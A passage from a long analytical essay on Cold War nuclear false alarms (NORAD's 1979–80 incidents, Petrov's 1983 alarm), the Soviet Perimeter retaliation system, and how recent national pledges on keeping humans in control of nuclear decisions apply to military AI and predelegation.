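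The officer was right because he did not follow the procedure. He also had a reason beyond instinct to doubt the radar, since other radars should have picked up the same missile.

### Simulated missiles on the live display

Five weeks later, on 9 November, NORAD was testing new software with a simulated Soviet attack. The test data got into the live warning system, which by design automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false and began the procedures for a mass attack. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a Threat Assessment Conference. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the episode to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum that Odom forwarded under the title *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

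Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the direct sensor data were inconsistent with a real attack. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on the way, but the radars that should have been tracking them had detected none. Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment, and says that the data flowed for three minutes. According to a headline on the National Security Archive's later collection of documents, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. That is hard to believe, because such a conclusion should have led to a conference with the president.

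By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post had taken off from Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. The plane, a converted Boeing 747 from which the president could command US forces in a nuclear war, left without the president or the secretary of defense.

Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also reacted. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that bomber crews went to their aircraft and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown told Carter that nobody activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert of any nuclear force. Brown wanted to reassure the president, but his version is safer to rely on because he gave it in a top secret report less than two weeks after the event, and Carter could easily have checked it. Bomber crews did go to their aircraft in June 1980, and later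 writers may have confused the two alarms.

After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers, however, reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money.

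Brown assured Carter that the false warning could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Yet test data entered the system as real data twice more within four months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March a new radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one. On 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position because of a mistaken order. No forces reacted on either day. Under the new rule, NORAD had told every command post about the second test 72 hours ahead and kept a telephone line open, so the officers recognised the error at once.

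### The faulty chip

Different equipment caused the alarms of May and June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A small computer called a multiplexer assembled the messages. A 46-cent chip in the multiplexer began to fail and randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, in different parts of the message and for different command posts.

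A count of 000 could therefore become 002, then 200. NORAD's own screens got their information by another route and stayed clear. Its staff could not see what they were sending out.

On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at almost the same moment the reserve centre's display showed 9,000. Nobody acted on either number, though NORAD began to investigate. (Random twos do not obviously account for 9,000, and the published explanations leave it there.)

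The failure on 3 June lasted half an hour. The first false display appeared at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. The table combines Brown's account to Carter, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), with the timeline Budura compiled at NORAD in *3/6 June False Indications* (1980).

| Minutes from first display | What happened | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 | The faulty chip |
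| Under 2 | SAC's duty controller orders bomber and tanker crews to start engines | A standing instruction |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles | The faulty chip |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles | The faulty chip |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a Missile Display Conference | The officer's decision |
| 24 | The officer raises it to a Threat Assessment Conference | The officer's decision |
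| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off | A standing procedure for such conferences |
| 32 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later | Decisions by officers at both posts |

During the display conference, the Pentagon's screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. The officers had even stronger evidence of an error, because no satellite or radar had reported anything, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and the command posts were getting different figures. Hart and Goldwater found that within minutes all the posts had concluded the data were wrong.

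NORAD then installed what it called a software trap to recognise the error and stop the false data from going out. It also put its computers back in their 3 June arrangement, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the trap did not catch it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the reserve centre's showed 2,020 and the Pentagon's showed six. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes.

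Brown did not explain why the trap failed. NORAD was still unsure of the cause when it wrote the software, and a fact sheet that Carter read on 5 June, which Brzezinski (1980) passed to the Pentagon, still called the cause "undetermined". The location of the fault may also have mattered. The multiplexer handled the data after the main computers did, so any earlier check would have found nothing wrong. Brown's report said that even later, NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again under test, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

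### When Odom woke Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation and told Odom to make sure SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back and said the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before he planned to call the president, Odom called a third time and said other warning systems showed no launches.

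In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, and so did IPS's version of *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). In the version on the Arms Control Association's site, Kimball (2019) changed the date to 3 June 1980 after the Archive released more documents in 2020.

The hour of the call to Brzezinski suggests June 1980, when the first false display appeared at 2:26 a.m. UPI (2019) also puts the November 1979 alarm at 3 a.m., but an abstract of a press report from the time, NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), gives the time only as morning. Pentagon officials said after the November alarm that it had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. The Archive suspected in 2012 that they were hiding the call to Brzezinski, but if the call came in June, there was no November call to hide. A headline in the Archive's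 later collection quotes Odom as writing about the conference on 3 June, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

Other details do not fit June well. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which were the popular explanation for November, and Kimball's corrected essay still attributes the June call to simulation software. If Odom learned of the alarm through the Threat Assessment Conference, as he had in October, he had about eight minutes for all three calls, and NORAD had already judged the data false. June 1980 is the more likely date, but retellings have probably added parts of the earlier alarm, and perhaps some drama, so the story is weak evidence of how close Carter came to having to decide.

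### Steps that followed without a judgement

In November 1979 the warning reached command centres in three countries without anyone deciding to send it. This saved warning time, but it also let a false classification reach every post before anyone had looked at it.

In June, SAC alerted its bombers under a standing authorization. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on "any indication of missile attack". Brown noted that SAC took these steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's staff telephoned NORAD about the display and were told that NORAD had no sign of a launch. The crews still went to their aircraft. The duty officer had the correct information within moments, but his instructions did not make the alert depend on it.

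Hart and Goldwater defended the alert, and they had a point. Submarine missiles could have reached the bomber bases within minutes, and a bomber on the ground with its engines off would not have survived. Starting the engines by mistake wasted fuel and sleep. The commander of SAC soon had the engines shut down, and none of the bombers taxied. Sending them towards the Soviet Union would have required further orders from senior leaders.

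The flight of the Pacific Command's airborne command post is harder to defend. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the Threat Assessment Conference on 3 June to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under the procedures, such a conference was a sign of danger, and the crew in the Pacific prepared to take off. The aircraft took off even though NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours. At Andrews, the crew of the president's command post had "automatically initiated" preparations for launch and taxied into position, but a watch officer told them to hold.

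The officer in Washington meant the conference as an all-clear. Whoever wrote the procedure had not allowed for that use of it.

### The inquiry and the repairs

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because "the human part correctly evaluated" the false information. They were less sure about the training. The officers had checklists, which the senators considered essential under such pressure, but no checklist could cover every situation. After the officers recognised the false data on 3 June, there was "an air of confusion" while they searched for the source, and the senators asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. Brown shared this worry and told Carter that he did not want repeated false alarms to cause a real one "to be ignored".

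The senators disliked how the Air Force had divided management of the warning system among several commands. But they still wanted one group to judge whether an attack was under way and another to run the response, because each task would be hard enough at such a moment.

They also blamed slow purchasing rules for obsolete equipment. NORAD had conceived its computer system in 1968 and brought it into use in 1979. Congress's auditors disagreed about the cause. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found no link between the purchasing rules and the false alerts, and blamed procedural errors and too few checks on outgoing messages. For the system's wider troubles it blamed scattered management and an order that NORAD use standard military computers, which were not up to the work. (GAO also lists a Threat Assessment Conference on 6 June. That is probably a mistake, since the White House's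 *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says that the alarm stayed below that level.)

NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and the command posts kept a telephone line permanently open. Engineers changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings with the numbers missing. They added a display that let NORAD see what it was sending, an alarm for any message that reported missiles, and a mathematical check on each message so that a command post could detect if a number had changed on the way. A separate test centre, which had been too expensive before November 1979, opened in Colorado Springs for $16 million.

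The most important change for the bomber crews was that, under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before sounding the alert. According to Budura's summary, SAC had to wait for either a NORAD report of medium or high confidence or direct sensor data. The change narrowed the advance permission without removing it, and added a short delay. Had the rule been in force on 3 June, the crews would probably not have been alerted.

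GAO told Congress in 1985 that NORAD had dealt with some of the faults but that "the false events have not stopped".

### Harold Brown's assurance

In June 1980 Brown told Carter that the automated parts of the system might occasionally mislead, but that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information (quoted in Time). Bartholomew (1980) made a similar argument to the secretary of state in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, writing that the computer worked only as a burglar alarm and had no direct role in a decision to retaliate.

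All the events of the seven months are consistent with this. People could reverse the steps taken under standing procedure, and each time officers found the error before the president had to make a decision. Brown also deserves credit for his candour in telling Carter a few days earlier that the faults further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious".

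But "no chance" was too strong. His promise covered ambiguous information, and somebody has to notice the ambiguity. This was fairly easy in November and June because the sensors were working and had detected nothing. It would have been harder if a real launch had coincided with the false one, a plausible scenario raised by Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied these accidents. On 15 March 1980, between the two computer failures, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed that night, the satellites would have confirmed a launch, though not one of 200 missiles.

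Sagan also pointed to political tension. Officers who already expected an attack might have launched bombers, or done worse, on the same evidence.

A president deciding whether to launch on warning would have depended on the officers' judgement, with only minutes to question it. Odom told Brzezinski that during the October alarm he could have put Brzezinski and the president on the line instantly, but only with "uncertain data on which no confident decision could have been made". A faster telephone connection would do little to reduce that uncertainty. The president's approval, unlike SAC's standing alert, would still have been a real decision, but it would have rested almost entirely on how other people had classified the data.

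Supporters of keeping the option argued that a surprise attack could destroy the land-based missiles in their silos. Wright replies that submarines would survive and could retaliate, so an enemy would gain little by destroying the silos. His argument is persuasive about the weapons but less persuasive about the people and communications needed to give the order, which were in poor shape in 1980. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom doubted that the country's leaders would survive a Soviet strike on the command system, and he wanted to spend money on that problem so that a president could wait out an attack. He compared the American plans to those of Germany and Russia in 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wrote that the response should come at a time of the president's choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

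Brown's assurance also covered only what Americans would do. Soviet leaders learned of the November alarm from the newspapers, if not sooner, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The administration replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, found the reply insulting and complained privately that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that his colleagues were complacent about them. After the June alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see American forces going on alert and react. An official would not rule it out, saying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

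## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the Perimeter launch system

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. He probably did less to prevent a nuclear war than people often say, because Soviet commanders seem to have planned to hold their fire until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. In the same period, Soviet engineers were developing Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders. It depended on those leaders giving permission in advance.

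### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

Petrov's bunker at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow, controlled Oko, a group of satellites that watched for missile launches from American territory. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) reconstructs the night of the false alarm from interviews and memoirs, since almost no documents are available. The Soviet military had accepted Oko for service only nine months earlier.

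A computer processed the satellites' data and classified what they had detected. That night it reported one launch and, a few minutes later, several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack". Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm a launch. Petrov then reported to the higher command post that he considered the alarm false.

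Petrov could not choose whether to tell his superiors about the missiles, because the computer had already sent the warning to the command post of the early-warning army. He could only send his opinion after it. In some retellings, such as NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States*, he instead decided not to tell them. From the command post, warnings went to the Air Defence Forces and then to the General Staff, which ran the armed forces. Podvig believes that the first alarm passed automatically through the whole chain.

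The designers intended the operator to have a small role. According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), the system sets the threat level by itself, though the operator can use a separate channel to argue that a warning is mistaken and should go no further. The chief designers defended this arrangement by arguing that highly qualified people write, test and improve the algorithm, whereas an operator has less training and is subject to emotion. They eventually removed the visual channel that operators could use to evaluate a warning. Ryabikhin gives no date for the removal, but Petrov's crew still had a picture in 1983, and the picture was more accurate than the algorithm.

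A high-level commission investigated and reported to the minister of defence. It reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. *C3I false alarms*, a list of Soviet warning errors, gives the cause as sunlight reflected off clouds onto the satellite's sensors. The crew's checks found nothing wrong because the equipment was working as designed, but its designers had not allowed for that light.

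### What Petrov had to go on

Petrov later explained his reasoning to the journalist David Hoffman. Shipler (2022) quotes him as saying "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He also knew that Oko was new and that false alarms happened. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even though relations with the United States were very bad.

The computer had compared a signal with a pattern. It had no information about why anyone would fire five missiles at a country with thousands of nuclear weapons, or about its own record of mistakes. Engineers could have added some of this information, and the system did distinguish between a single target, a group, and a massive launch, but a program can't easily provide independent grounds for doubting its own output.

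Petrov also noticed that Soviet radars had not detected any missiles, but this was weak evidence. Radars on Soviet territory could pick up an intercontinental missile only in the later part of its flight, so even in a real attack they would have detected nothing during the five minutes or so Petrov took to decide. The American officers who dismissed NORAD's false warnings had an easier task because their satellites were working and showed no launches, while Petrov's false warning came from the Soviet satellites.

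Stanislav Petrov put the odds at 50-50 and spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", so his report of a false alarm was a judgement under great uncertainty. His best argument was that a deliberate first strike would involve far more than five missiles. But an accidental launch of five American missiles would have looked much the same to him, and he might have dismissed that too.

Another officer might have given more weight to the political situation. At the time, the United States was preparing to deploy Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles in Europe, and NATO was organizing a military exercise (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, then the deputy head of the General Staff, later told interviewers for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon, that "war was not considered imminent" (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull,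 1995). He had an interest in making the General Staff look calm, but Petrov's view of the danger was similar.

### Whether his superiors would have fired

Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war depends on what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack. *Stanislav Petrov*, an encyclopedia entry, suggests that his superiors might have launched missiles in response. Podvig disputes this in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), although he praises Petrov's courage and does not doubt his account.

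At least three command centres above Petrov's would have assessed the warning, and Podvig is confident that one of them would have recognized the error. If none had, the General Staff would have set up a conference call with the political leadership. The call probably had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig thinks they could at most have issued a "preliminary command" at that stage.

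In peacetime, Soviet launch equipment physically could not carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connected the links so that an order could get through. After sending it, the leaders would have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. They could still have decided not to retaliate, for instance if a single warhead had exploded and they thought it was an accident.

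The Soviet response to other false alarms supports this account. On 13 January 1978, while showing his system to a visiting party official, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Command centres up to the General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China. Nobody began the procedure for retaliation. However, the early-warning army called off the alarm only about seven minutes before the supposed missiles were due to land.

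In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the Soviet land-based missiles. Only one obeyed. Unlike the American bomber crews in June 1980, the others recognized the mistake and disregarded the standard procedure.

Some specialists describe a more dangerous Soviet system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* says the system was built on launch on warning. Dvorkin (2015), a retired general, lists launch on warning as one of three types of strike that the Cold War produced, along with a first strike and retaliation. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig, called launch on warning the main option in Soviet doctrine.

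Podvig changed his mind partly because of notes that Gennady Khromov wrote in a copy of that book. Khromov had worked since the 1960s for the commission that oversaw the Soviet arms industry. According to Podvig's *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture?* (2019), Khromov objected that the book forced Soviet plans into American terms. Soviet planners distinguished launching before any warhead had landed from launching after the first explosions, while the attack was still going on. Khromov wrote that they had never relied on launching before the explosions.

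This is good evidence because an insider was correcting a specific passage, but it is still one man's recollection. Viktor Surikov, who worked on missiles and their control systems for over 30 years, told Hines that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first, because well-informed leaders did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and respond. Akhromeev, by contrast, thought any decision would take so long that the Soviet Union "would be stuck with a responsive strike".

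The dispute matters less for the night of 26 September because, even according to the 2001 chapter, a launch order required radars to confirm the attack, and the radars would have found nothing. If people followed the procedures, an alarm from Oko alone could not have started a war. Podvig adds that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, and that Petrov didn't know either.

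A more realistic danger was that the leaders would issue the preliminary command because of a false alarm. Podvig thinks they would have been fairly willing to send it, since it launched nothing. But it also gave advance permission to retaliate.

### How Perimeter was meant to work

Because Soviet leaders waited for explosions, a first strike could have killed them or cut them off from their forces, the same risk that had worried Eisenhower. Perimeter was a backup for that situation.

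Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a few people. Bruce Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system and checked key details with American officials. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described it to the American public. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel, wrote a book on nuclear command that Podvig draws on, and Hoffman described the crew. Their accounts agree on most of the sequence:

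1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on. In Blair's account, the General Staff sends a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The 2001 chapter attributes the permission to the supreme commander, who would probably give it together with the preliminary command.
2. Sensors watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Surikov, who worked on their design, listed seismic, light and radiation sensors.
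3. Other equipment checks whether the station can still communicate with the leadership and the General Staff.
4. A small crew is on duty in a bunker. In an interview that Daily Kos (2009) published, Hoffman described three or four officers in a concrete globe deep underground. They had a checklist of three questions: whether the switch was on, whether they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and whether there was evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three answers were yes, they could launch the retaliation.
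5. Command rockets take off. They carry radio transmitters, and for 20 to 50 minutes they broadcast the launch order and codes to the missile fields below. Missiles in silos can then fire without any action by their local crews.

The Soviet Union tested the system on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, the General Staff activated it from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and the radio station sent the launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both flights, which were 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

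### The crew's discretion and the "Dead Hand"

Blair and Hoffman disagree about the crew's role. In Blair's account, the crew carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while the machinery formed and sent the launch order. In Hoffman's, the officers were "empowered" to launch, so presumably they could also have refused. Podvig considers the extent of the crew's autonomy unknown, but concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

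The crew's review was only nominal if Blair is right, whereas Hoffman's account puts a human in the loop with a narrow task. The officers could check whether the three conditions held, but the checklist didn't cover who had attacked, whether the explosions were an accident, or whether retaliation would do any good. The leaders had either settled those questions in advance by turning the switch or left them unsettled.

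Part of the confusion about automation comes from the final step, in which missiles fire from their silos without a local crew. That step is automated, but somebody may still have had to launch the command rockets. Podvig made this point in the comments under *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), replying to a reader who cited another of Blair's articles.

Soviet engineers also proposed a system with no crew. Many writers call this version the "Dead Hand", though others use the name for Perimeter as a whole. Surikov told Hines that he and his staff had designed a trigger that would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. His institute's director and the Central Committee secretary responsible for the arms industry approved it. Akhromeev, by then chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and Surikov said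 it "was never realized".

The 2001 chapter describes an early plan in which Perimeter, once activated, would have launched its command rockets automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a certain period. The plan worked like the drone gun's countdown and abort button, but applied to the whole missile force. Officials rejected it because they might not be able to stop the process once it had started.

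Other testimony suggests that the system did exist. *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010) summarizes an interview with Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee adviser, who described a working system in which sensors would launch the command rockets once leaders had removed a block. Korobushin, the general who supposedly advised against the trigger, had told Hines months before Surikov's interview that the system existed.

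The best evidence against a fully automatic version is a Central Committee document from 1985, which Podvig published. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the department responsible for the arms industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that leaders would activate in a crisis. An official in his position is unlikely to have asked for a system the country already had. The document doesn't rule out a later change of policy, but it was written at the time, unlike the interviews, which took place years later. Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union never operated Perimeter in a fully automatic mode.

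### Predicted and observed attacks

Oko's warning was a prediction that warheads would land, based on light reaching a sensor. Perimeter's sensors were supposed to detect explosions that had already happened, which are much harder to mistake for something else. A nuclear explosion both shakes the ground and gives off radiation, so neither sunlight on clouds nor an earthquake would produce the same readings. Perimeter also required more evidence than the Atlantic commander's 1959 instructions, which let him infer an attack on the United States from silence alone.

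Detecting an explosion does not show who caused it. A single warhead that exploded by accident in Moscow could have met both of Perimeter's physical conditions by setting off the sensors and killing the leaders. Living leaders might have recognized an accident and held back, but the officers in the bunker, working from their three questions, would have had less reason to do so.

Waiting for explosions was also expensive, because enough weapons had to survive them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began hardening its missiles, from the electronics to the outer body, so they could launch while warheads were landing nearby. Khromov thought this cost as much as building the hardened silos had a decade earlier. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that the survivors could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

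In return, the leaders had less need to hurry. Podvig wrote in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) that launch on warning leaves so little time that the procedures have to be "almost automatic". A Soviet leader who received an alarm could instead send the preliminary command, give Perimeter its permission and wait. If the alarm was false, no explosions would follow. Yarynich seems to have had this in mind when he said, in History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." A copy of the same article, circulated as *Soviet Doomsday Machine*, calls Perimeter "no hair-trigger device" because it was designed to lie semi-dormant until a high official switched it on.

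The argument is partly persuasive, because a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But it works only if the leader trusts the system, and Surikov's remarks suggest that some insiders did not trust their forces to survive an attack. If Podvig is right about Soviet planning, the Soviet Union had already chosen by the early 1970s, before Perimeter existed, to wait for explosions before retaliating. Perimeter would then have made an existing policy more believable to the people who had to follow it. No Soviet leader is known to have held back in a crisis because of Perimeter.

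Like Eisenhower's instructions, Perimeter was too secret to do much to deter an attack. Belyakov had proposed notifying the adversary when the automatic system was switched on, presumably to deter a strike on the leadership. Instead, the American public learned about Perimeter from Blair in 1993. The Independent reported that other specialists thought his claim unlikely but by no means impossible.

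Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis, which is also when leaders would have switched Perimeter on. Doing so would have replaced the risk of a hasty decision with the risk that a crew or a machine would misread events after losing contact. This was probably an improvement, because a false alarm is much more likely than an accidental nuclear explosion that also kills the leadership.

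### Perimeter today

In 2011, General Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter was on combat duty. Ryabikhin, who reports the interview, warns that most other information about the system comes from rumour, including a claim that its central component uses artificial intelligence. Nobody outside the Russian government can say with confidence how much the present crew is allowed to decide.

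Russia's official policy has since moved towards launch on warning. In its 2020 nuclear doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it has "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way to attack it or its allies. A 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, since the geography that made launch on warning so risky for the Soviet Union has not changed. But Russia has the technical ability to launch before anything has exploded. If it came to rely on that option, a false alarm like the one in 1983 would be much more dangerous than it was then.

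## Promises to keep nuclear decisions in human hands

As armed forces adopt artificial intelligence, all five countries that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have publicly promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan have made similar statements. None of the main promises clearly forbids predelegation or a launch on sensor reports alone, and only the broadest would restrict the use of computers to sort warning data before an officer sees it.

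### What each phrase covers

A launch in response to an attack has three stages. Officers assess sensor reports and brief the leader, the leader decides, and crews carry out the order.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), where they undertook to keep people involved in, and in control of, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning stage. It should cover an officer's assessment of a satellite report, and probably the choice to call a threat conference like those of 1979 and 1980. The clause does not mention AI, so it applies to older automation too. The Soviet warning system of 1983 would have had trouble meeting it because, although Petrov was involved, the computer sent its alarm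 up the chain before he could object, so he did not control what reached his superiors.

The three governments did not define "control" or list the critical actions, so each can decide for itself whether discarding a faint radar track, for example, counts as one.

The United States restated the promise in May 2026, in its national report to that year's Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. The Arms Control Association quotes the report as promising a human "in the loop", "in all cases", for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Biden administration's October 2022 version applied to "all actions critical to" those decisions, which called for a person at every important step. The 2026 version drops those words. On a strict reading, a single officer somewhere in the warning chain could satisfy it, though the change may just be tidier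 drafting.

France's report referred back to the 2022 promise. Russia wrote that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role", with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. Russia has also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reports that the conference ended without consensus, so the 2026 promises are statements by individual governments rather than an agreed text.

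China's most recent written statement, in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, calls for human beings to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for weapons to remain under human control. Responsibility by itself is a weak test, because a person can be responsible for a decision without making it. The commander of the base with the drone gun, for example, was responsible for Thursday night's shot but slept through it.

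Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the leader's decision. The statement would still allow one computer to assemble everything the leader knows about an attack and another to pass the order to the missiles. The Congressional Research Service says in *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) that it is unclear whether either country has taken any steps in line with the statement.

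*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual U.S. defence law, concentrates on the last stage. In it, Congress declared that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions on nuclear use. A positive action is something a person does, such as turning a key, so the principle excludes a system that launches unless somebody stops it. But a missile crew that turns its keys after receiving a valid order satisfies the principle, even if nobody in the crew knows anything about the attack.

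Section 1638 also protects the operation of the weapons and the checking of messages from commanders, which travel from the president down to the forces. The policy does not mention the warning data that travel up to the president, though an opening passage lists early warning as an area where AI could "strengthen the security" of the networks. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, takes the section to allow AI in early warning as long as people keep the final authorization (*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*). That reading goes a little beyond the text, since protecting a network from hackers is different from judging whether a missile is on its way. Still, nothing in Section 1638 clearly forbids AI from making that judgement.

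The newest promise is the vaguest. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both men agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This presumably includes nuclear use. But a human can be involved without having control, and Bessent was speaking in a television interview about what the two men had discussed. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint statement in Shenzhen announcing a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it set out no steps for managing them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia,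 U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### Which arrangements would break them

The table shows whether a country would break each promise by giving its commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, keeping the option of launching before any warhead has landed, or letting AI filter its warning data.

| Promise | Predelegation | Launch while under attack | AI that filters or ranks warnings |
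|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and French paper, 2022 | Human control: no. "Positive control": arguable | Human control: no. "Sufficient time": arguable | Yes, if nobody controls what the filter hides |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | No | No |
| Section 1638 | No | No | Probably not |
| US national report, 2026 | No | No | Arguable |
| Russian national report, 2026 | Arguable | No | Only if the machine's part became decisive |

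Predelegation passes most of these tests because a commander is human. The promise in the US report refers to the president's decisions. If advance permission counts as one, people still inform it and carry it out. If not, the promise does not apply to the commander's decision. Section 1638 concerns only AI, so Eisenhower's 1959 instructions would have been compatible with it.

Other promises are harder to reconcile with predelegation. In the 2022 paper, the three governments also promised "persistent positive control" of their weapons to prevent accidents and unauthorized detonations, but predelegation rules out locks that need codes from the capital, which removes one barrier to unauthorized use. Russia promised oversight by its highest leaders, but a commander may be acting because those leaders are dead. Russia could answer that they exercised their oversight when they wrote the instructions.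 Britain went further in its 2022 defence AI strategy by promising "human political control" at all times, which an officer acting alone would find hard to claim.

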